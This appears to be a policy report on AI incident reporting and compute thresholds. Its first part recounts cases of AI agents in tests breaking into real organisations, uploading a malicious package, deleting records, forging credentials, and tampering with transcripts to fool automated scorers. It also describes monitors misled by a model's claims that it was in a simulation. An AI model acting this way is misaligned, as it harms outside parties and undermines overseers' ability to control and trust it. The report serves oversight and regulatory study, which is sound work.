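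The people who studied the attack most closely gave different explanations for it. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their test online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). These explanations overlap, but OpenAI, METR and Carreira would each give a different cause on an incident report form.

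### What Anthropic found in its stored transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In each case Claude, Anthropic's model, had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test had been set up wrongly and it did.

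On 27 July Anthropic notified its testing partner and began contacting the three affected organisations. It had reached two by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems. The removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, and Anthropic had to tell PyPI's staff about the incident.

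Anthropic had the evidence of the problem all along. It says in a footnote that it generally stores records of its benchmark tests. This is one of the few public statements about how a developer treats its internal logs, but it does not give a retention period. The company accepts that monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

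The July search also missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. It happened during a set of tests that had internet access. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked this set. Staff came across it in August while assembling material for a separate METR investigation.

A later assessment by Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from reinforcement learning and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first picked out the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

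This is the best public evidence so far that a developer keeps transcripts from testing and training in bulk. Anthropic had kept the January transcript for at least six months. But the company doesn't claim to have searched everything, and an AI reviewer can miss things. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they failed to flag it because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake.

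Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, largely because Claude had said it believed its targets were simulated. To test this, researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

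The reported harm also became more serious. In July Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. According to the later assessment, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A regulator that received only the July account would have known about only part of the damage and would have had an explanation that Anthropic later withdrew.

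### Why developers were late

A developer may report an event late because it never had a record of the event, because nobody searched the record it had, or because someone who knew did not tell the people who needed to know. The published cases contain little evidence of missing records and a good deal of evidence for the other two causes.

A different kind of failure at Anthropic came closest to leaving no record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, certain safety filters did not run on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people used these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so there was no list of exchanges to review. The raw transcripts still existed, but finding the dangerous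 exchanges would have required searching about 133 million.

Anthropic's four break-ins went unnoticed because nobody had searched the records, which also explains much of OpenAI's delay in discovering its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had transcripts of the attack from the start, but it had mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents that helped staff write software, rather than agents in training and tests. Even after reading Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI first asked about its own data, since nothing yet suggested to its staff that the attackers might be their own agents.

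OpenAI also failed to tell its incident-response leaders what other staff had known about the message board since late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests within two days of the alert on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. Sharing the earlier warnings might have prevented the attack or made OpenAI suspect its own agents sooner.

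The Australian case seems to combine both problems. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, but didn't notify the responsible agency until 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. A better search could have shortened only the first delay.

Google's four-month delay over its Gemini model is harder to classify. A company can be slow to confirm an event because it lacks logs, has not read the logs it has, or disagrees with an outsider about what happened.

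| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer or tester found it | When the affected party heard | Cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Alert on 19 July, connected with Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI explained its role on 20 July | Unsearched records; earlier warnings not passed on |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unclear | August | 10 September, 84 days after the event | Probably an unsearched record, then a known event not passed on |
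| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, although PyPI had removed one package | 24 July, at least 85 days after the earliest | From 27 July | Unsearched records |
| Fourth break-in during a test (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic | August, at least 182 days later | After its discovery | Unsearched record, which the July search also missed |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Unclear | 72 days later | Police received the tip itself in July | Unclear |
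| Gemini break-in (Google) | May | Unclear | Confirmed about four months later | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute test | July | The institute's monitoring | Contained within an hour, reportedly | The maintainer dealt with the agent directly | Little delay |
| Contact with an outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Alert within 15 minutes | Unclear | Little delay |

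The UK institute, and OpenAI in September, found incidents quickly because software was monitoring the agents while they worked. The institute's case also shows that the developer may not hold the records. Anthropic says it still plans to assess the transcripts from an incident the institute reported while testing Mythos 5.

These cases are a biased sample because they mostly involve events that somebody found and that were serious enough to disclose. An incident that the developer did not record and the victim did not notice could not appear in the table, so the cases probably understate how often records are missing. They also make the companies that search hardest look worst. Anthropic, for example, had break-ins to announce in July only because it went looking for them. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers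 to log such events systematically.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

Only California's law was in force in July. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so the breach could qualify only under the category for deceptive models, which doesn't require harm. The legal commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of that category and finds each one uncertain.

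They first ask whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which might count as deceptive, but they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this element was arguably met. ExploitGym was meant to measure skill at cyberattacks but, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

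They consider the last element the hardest to satisfy, because the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities can make its mistakes more dangerous, and they see only a distant connection between this breach and an event that kills dozens of people.

The reports published in August considerably strengthen the case for deception. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its collection showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that some succeeded on a small scale. OpenAI reported that agents also forged administrator credentials. But in the cases METR saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. A lawyer could argue that a scorer is not one of the developer's "controls" because it only marks the agents'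 work. That argument is weaker for the forged credentials, which gave agents access that OpenAI had meant to deny them.

The new evidence on catastrophic risk is less decisive. OpenAI itself calls the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape" and says the attack was the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. This supports the view that the breach revealed a serious danger, but regulators cannot tell from it how much more likely a catastrophe had become.

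Timing would have been a problem even if OpenAI had wanted to apply the test carefully. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, a report to California would have been due on 4 August. METR did not receive the fuller set of transcripts until mid-August, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether the incident involved deception before its outside investigators had seen most of the evidence.

California judged that the breach did not meet its reporting threshold. But OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules for general-purpose models cover serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. The same attack could therefore fall outside California's reporting duty and still concern European officials, although the notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had to send it.

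### Which data items the records could supply

The table below compares the items that incident rules require, or depend on, with what OpenAI and Anthropic could produce. "At once" means that OpenAI had the information by 21 July, two days after the alert that started its investigation. Both companies are large and were investigating serious incidents under public scrutiny, so a smaller developer, or one investigating a minor event, might do worse.

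| Data item | Availability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the alert | At once | OpenAI's monitoring software recorded it to the minute |
| Short description | At once | OpenAI published one on 21 July |
| Link with internal use or testing | At once | Staff connected the alert with ExploitGym on the day it arrived |
| Models involved | At once, in outline | OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, but took until 29 July to shut down a related version |
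| Start of the incident | After investigation | OpenAI traced related activity back to April, and someone had to choose which event counted as the beginning |
| Organisations affected | After investigation | OpenAI found other affected parties after Hugging Face, and Anthropic had trouble reaching one organisation |
| Extent of the harm | After investigation | Anthropic later added that one of its models had deleted records |
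| Number of agents | After investigation | METR counted them from the message board and transcripts |
| Attempts at deception | After investigation | METR needed transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning |
| Contributing factors | After investigation | OpenAI identified impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents |
| Single root cause | Not shown to be available | OpenAI and METR emphasised different motives, and Anthropic found no single source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning |
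| Exact time of every action | Not shown to be available | OpenAI said that reconstructing these for METR's transcripts was not feasible in the time available |
| Increase in catastrophic risk | Not shown to be available | Neither company published a measurement that would settle the legal test |
| Complete list of similar events and near misses | Not shown to be available | Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, and its wider search still left some tests out |

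## What compute-reporting rules ask developers to count

The European Union requires AI developers to notify it when a model's training compute exceeds or will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and to give the figure. California and New York use a threshold ten times higher to decide which companies their frontier AI laws cover, but neither state requires the figure in incident reports or in the reports that developers publish with each model. In all three places, the total depends on which computations the developer includes, so two developers with identical records could honestly calculate totals on opposite sides of a threshold.

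### The European notification

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or it becomes known that it will.

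The two weeks can therefore start before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say developers should estimate the total before they start the main pre-training run, because companies allocate computing power well in advance. If a developer estimates on 1 March that a planned model will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the notification is due by 15 March. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring its compute for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats a model as the same model however the developer changes it after pre-training begins, so a model released at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further training.

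The notification should contain two main data items:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations

The developer can use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, but it must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. An error within that margin can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, a developer that estimates 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP could have a true total of 1.17 × 10^25.

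A separate documentation duty applies to many smaller models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The developer must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. A developer may need two compute totals for one model, because the 10^23 test counts only compute that directly changed the model's parameters, while the 10^25 test uses a broader cumulative total.

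Developers may have to do some of this work anyway. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that developers will need to track compute for other purposes under the Act, such as calculating energy consumption.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but not these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital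 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The notification duty may not cover every large model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. But a purely experimental model that the company never intends to release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, could still fall outside the duty, however much compute its training used.

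### The American state thresholds

The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26 operations. A developer must count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications" it makes to an earlier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same wording.

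When a developer releases a frontier model in either state, it must publish facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, but not the training compute. The compute threshold only determines whether the law applies, so the developer has the easier job of working out whether it passed the threshold instead of calculating an exact total. A company whose main run alone took 5 × 10^26 FLOP knows that it is covered without counting its smaller jobs. A precise count matters for companies close to the threshold, which are also the ones an official would find hardest to identify without a reported number.

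Under both laws, the compute that matters for a company that has only started training is the amount it intends to use. The best record of that is probably an internal plan or a chip reservation, since the total in the usage logs would still be too low.

California may revise its definition. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend changes every year. The department must consider how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Verification would be easier if developers reported their compute totals.

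New York has already simplified its rules. Its original law covered models that had passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also used compute to define the large developers that have extra duties. As Morrison Foerster notes, the amended law defines them by revenue, a figure any company with audited accounts can look up.

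### The federal rule that never took effect

The United States came close to a federal requirement for regular compute reports. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their most powerful models, including their safety test results. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that no known model had passed that threshold by the end of 2024, although around 20 appeared to have passed the EU's threshold.

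The order also had a threshold for computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives as a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Capacity is simpler to report than training compute because the owner can work it out from the equipment without knowing how it was used.

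In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, with thresholds for both models and clusters. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it, and the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 deal with incidents.

Ansari argues that the order still showed that compute-based reporting is administratively workable. That seems generous, since the order could have applied to only a few models and the quarterly reports never started. Ansari also observes, with better support, that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures from companies, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

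The order also left open whether fine-tuning counted. A company could have trained a model to just below 10^26 operations and then improved it with extensive fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because their data suggested that performance improved by a statistically significant amount (about 2%) at around that point. California and New York count all of the developer's later fine-tuning.

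### Runs, experiments and training data

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the main alternative to the Commission's approach. It would count all the compute a developer uses on a project before the final system is ready, with exemptions for free, openly available resources and for work done only to reduce risks to society. The Commission counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which leaves out a good deal more. The state laws have only one sentence on what to count, which covers training and later modifications.

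Suppose a developer abandons a training run halfway through because of a mistake in the settings, then starts again from scratch. The Commission does not explicitly mention abandoned runs, but it excludes compute that improved the model only through lessons people learned, so the first run probably wouldn't count. If the developer had resumed from a saved copy instead, the earlier work would count as part of the finished model. The state laws refer to "the original training run" without specifying whether that includes a failed attempt. Casper and colleagues would include it, because they think developers could otherwise hide a substantial part of a project by labelling it as discarded.

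Small experiments raise the same issue. The Commission excludes exploratory research, even if it leads to a more efficient way of training, and the state laws don't mention it. Casper and colleagues are less definite about this research than about failed runs. Because a company's research feeds into many models, they accept that some ambiguity is inevitable and want developers to explain their choices in a report.

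Developers also use AI models to generate training material, known as synthetic data. If the data are not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate them, even for samples the developer discards, as long as some are used. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, none of it counts. The developer's records therefore have to show how much compute each batch took and whether any of the batch was used.

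The state laws do not mention synthetic data, and a developer could reasonably argue that producing it comes before the "training run". Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to produce synthetic data, unless the data were already free and open.

All of these rules count at least some of the compute used for reinforcement learning. The state laws name it explicitly, and the Commission includes all compute that directly changes the model's parameters. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a "reward model", the trained model that often scores the main model's practice attempts. It doesn't specifically address the compute the main model uses to produce those attempts, but its general rule suggests that this counts, since the model improves by learning from them. The state laws don't specify whether either counts.

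Casper and colleagues' broader rule would presumably also count training the reward model, unless its only purpose was safety. The rule would exempt fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, for example, but only if that work does not also make the model more capable. If a developer taught a model to be useful and to refuse such requests in the same run, it would have to separate the two or count the whole run.

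### Models built from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which can pass on much of the teacher's ability with little compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but would count the compute used to generate the student's training data if the data were private.

Casper and colleagues consider this exclusion the most serious loophole. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say its developer produced it partly by distilling a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the $6 million does not include R1's training. They credit the Commission with counting teacher models, but they were describing the draft guidelines. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission changed its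 position on several points.

One reasonable argument for excluding the teacher's compute is that if a company distils one large teacher into five small students, counting the teacher in full each time would put the same compute into five totals and could make a modest student look like a frontier model. As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that reusing a model can save up to about ten times the compute, and adjusting the student's total accordingly. The state laws do not mention teacher models.

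Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes very little compute. The Commission adds up the compute used to train the original models. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore count as one with 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, though neither original was. The state laws refer to modifying "a preceding foundation model" and don't specify how to count two. Casper and colleagues would include the originals' compute unless those models were openly available. They suggest that regulators might still count open models the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, because a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the total.

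Under the European Commission's test, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. The company may not know the original figure, because the first developer has no duty to publish it. If the company can't estimate it either, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model must send its own notification. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional.

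California and New York have no such fraction. They define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, which seems to leave out a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*. The final version, which the governor vetoed, also required the fine-tuning to cost at least $10 million. Casper and colleagues say that regulators may find a second threshold of this kind appealing, but they don't recommend a specific one.

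### One project under three definitions

An invented project shows the effect of these choices. A company trains a new model partly on private data generated by a larger teacher model, which it also built and has not released. It abandons one run before completing the final one. Figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the state threshold is 10.

| Activity | Compute used | State laws, read narrowly | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
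|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abandoned run | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small experiments | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training the teacher model | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15.2 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 15.0 |

Under the narrow definition, the project took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so this model would not bring the company under California's or New York's law. Under the broadest definition, it took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company would have to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission whichever definition it uses, because the final run alone took six times the EU threshold. It would report 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the Commission.

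The state laws would not cover the project even if officials used the EU's method. They would cover it if officials also counted the compute from either the teacher model or the abandoned run, so whether a company has any reporting duties can depend on a single unresolved question.

The broad definition also requires many more records. The narrow total covers two activities that the company knew were part of this model. For the broad total, the company also needs compute figures for experiments that may have taken place before the project had a name, and for a run that nobody had reason to document once it had failed.

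Casper and colleagues would require developers to submit something like this table, with supporting evidence. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation, give the resulting compute and cost, and justify any estimates or exemptions. An official could then recalculate the total under a different definition, which would be impossible if the developer reported only a single number. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports could be burdensome and put sensitive information at risk.

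They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger the rules. Data written by people costs money but uses no compute, while data written by a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute, so a company could stay under a single limit by switching from one to the other. SB 1047 and New York's original law instead required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid the rules by staying below either one.

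### Whether compute is a good guide to risk

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The objection is serious because developers can make models more capable without much more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when a model answers questions can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. If so, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 when its developer lets it work longer on each answer. None of the thresholds count this extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite Sandra Wachter's warning that a threshold encourages developers to get below it without necessarily making their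 models less dangerous.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, a tenfold increase in roughly 20 months. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service, and according to Ansari they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year.

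Supporters of thresholds reply that compute only has to identify the models that officials should examine more closely. The German position paper supports adding a capability test, but says current benchmarks are too unsettled to provide legal certainty on their own.

This reply is more convincing for the EU than for the American states, because the EU can correct the filter's mistakes in both directions. A developer whose model passed the 10^25 threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results, but promises of safety measures don't count. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable or influential enough. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had made the detailed criteria for designation a lower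 priority.

SB 53 has no equivalent procedure. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be unusually dangerous, California could not require its developer to report incidents under SB 53 unless the legislature changed the definition.

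## What compute records exist, and how a total is calculated from them

A developer's ordinary records show how many chips a training job used, how long it ran and how much text the model processed. They don't usually include the total training compute, so someone has to calculate it from these numbers. The two standard methods can agree closely, but a wrong assumption about how fast the chips worked can change the answer by half, which is enough to put some models on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

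### The records and who holds them

In a shared computer cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs. Its log normally records who started each job, how many chips it used, and when it began and ended. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran gives chip-hours, which research papers usually call GPU-hours because most AI chips are graphics processing units. A developer can add a job's chip-hours to a model's total only if somebody labelled the job with the model's name or a project code.

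The chips also produce telemetry, which is readings such as power draw and activity. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for FLOPs and memory use. Each reading covers one chip at one time, so a developer would need the scheduler log to work out which model the chip was training.

Two other records are easier to connect to a model. The training configuration is a file of settings that includes the model's size, the amount of text in each training step and the number of steps. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a run of 500,000 steps with 4 million tokens in each would process 2 trillion tokens. The second record comes from an experiment tracker, which is software that stores measurements during the run, such as the model's errors, the training speed and the number of tokens processed so far.

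Cloud invoices exist only for rented chips. Ansari reports that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use, partly for billing and fraud detection. But one cloud company's records don't cover what a customer rents elsewhere or runs in its own buildings, and a single account's charges may cover several models at once.

Power data are the least direct record of a model's training, since a meter may cover a whole building. Training reports sometimes calculate energy from chip-hours instead of reading it from a meter. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss language model, assumes 560 watts for each chip module over an estimated 90-day run and calculates a total of about 5 gigawatt-hours. An official could not use that total to check the chip-hours, because it was calculated from them.

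| Record | Usual unit | Who holds it | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Chip-hours per job | Whoever runs the cluster | Only if the job's label does |
| Chip telemetry | Operations, activity, watts | Whoever runs the cluster | No |
| Experiment tracker | Tokens, steps, speed | Developer, sometimes a software supplier | Yes, for each run |
| Training configuration | Parameters, tokens per step, number of steps | Developer | Yes |
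| Cloud invoice | Chip-hours and money | Cloud company and developer | Usually only the account |
| Power data | Kilowatt-hours | Utility and data-centre operator | No |

Published training reports show how hard it can be to assign chip-hours to a model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, lists the chip-hours for each stage of the released version, about 53,000 in all. The list leaves out tests, retries, discarded runs and experiments. It also leaves out chip time used for translation, which the EU might count if the translated text became private training data. For one stage, the developers counted all the time they had the cluster, including start-up and recovery, so the total may mix definitions of a chip-hour.

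The gap is larger in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on the Swiss model's successor. The logged production runs came to about 2 million chip-hours, out of a project allocation of 9 million. The logged figure leaves out some training phases missing from the published table, as well as later fine-tuning, evaluation, experiments and idle time. A regulator could not tell from these two figures how much of the other 7 million hours should count. The cluster's own log may be more complete than the published table, but someone would still have to decide which jobs to include.

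In the Census Bureau's card sort, nearly every company could easily report its total revenue, but few could easily divide it by specific industry. Similarly, a developer probably knows its total chip-hours much better than the share that went into one model.

### Calculating from the model's design

The European Commission (2025) describes both standard methods in the annex to its guidelines. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of text:

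C ≈ 6 × P × D

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- P is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, software works out how to improve the model by calculating how the error depends on the inputs to each layer and, separately, on each parameter. Each of these two calculations takes about another 2 FLOP, so the total is about 6.

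The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers' own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. The short formula leaves out some operations, including most of those in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer, and in training on very long documents it can take as much as everything else combined.

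*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the emissions from AI training, reports that empirical studies usually put the multiplier between 5 and 8. For Apertus, that range would give a total between 5.3 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The upper end is a third higher than the total from a multiplier of 6, slightly more than the 30% error that the Commission allows.

The Commission restricts the formula to "large" models, for which attention should be a minor part of the total. It counts a model as large if it has well over one-twelfth as many parameters as there are tokens in the input. This test doesn't help a developer decide when it can ignore attention, because even for a million-token input, one-twelfth is only about 83,000 parameters, and modern language models have billions.

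### Calculating from the hardware

The second method uses the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is each chip's theoretical peak speed, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed which the run achieved.

If the number of chips changed during training, the developer does the calculation for each period and adds up the results.

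The main Apertus run took about 6 million chip-hours, or 2.16 × 10^10 chip-seconds. This figure replaces N × L, the number of chips multiplied by the running time in seconds. The chips have about the same peak speed as an H100, for which the Commission uses 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Running at full speed throughout, they would have performed about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The remaining input is utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a range of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta that also trained on H100s. With 40%, the calculation is:

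C = (2.16 × 10^10) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This total is about 36% higher than the first method's. Most of the gap probably comes from using another model's utilisation. The result would match the developers' estimate of 6.74 × 10^24 if Apertus had run at about 32% utilisation.

| Method for Apertus 70B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Design formula | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Developers' detailed estimate | 6.74 × 10^24 |
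| Hardware formula, 30% utilisation | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Hardware formula, 40% utilisation | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Hardware formula, 50% utilisation | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Hardware formula, 100% utilisation | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its examples of the hardware method. A developer that used this assumption for Apertus would get a total above the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though the other evidence puts the model about a third below it. Developers therefore need to measure utilisation, which they can do if the experiment tracker recorded training speed. They multiply tokens per second by 6 and by the number of parameters, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips.

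This also means the two methods are not fully independent. If a developer works out utilisation from the token count and then multiplies it by the chip-hours, it has mostly repeated the first calculation. Comparing the two totals can still reveal a missing week of logs or a misplaced decimal point.

### A developer's count, stage by stage

A model trained in several stages needs a separate calculation for each stage. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full example in *Thomson*. They further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, for legal, tax and news work at the information company Thomson Reuters. They calculated the total with the Commission's hardware formula and counted only their own training.

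| Stage | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | 36,337 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 1,002 | 66% | 0.05 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 15,360 | 35% | 0.43 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 35,144 | 56% | 1.60 × 10^23 |
| Total | 87,842 | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Reinforcement learning took more than half of the chip-hours and about 44% of the estimated compute. A developer that kept good records only of pre-training would miss a large part of the total.

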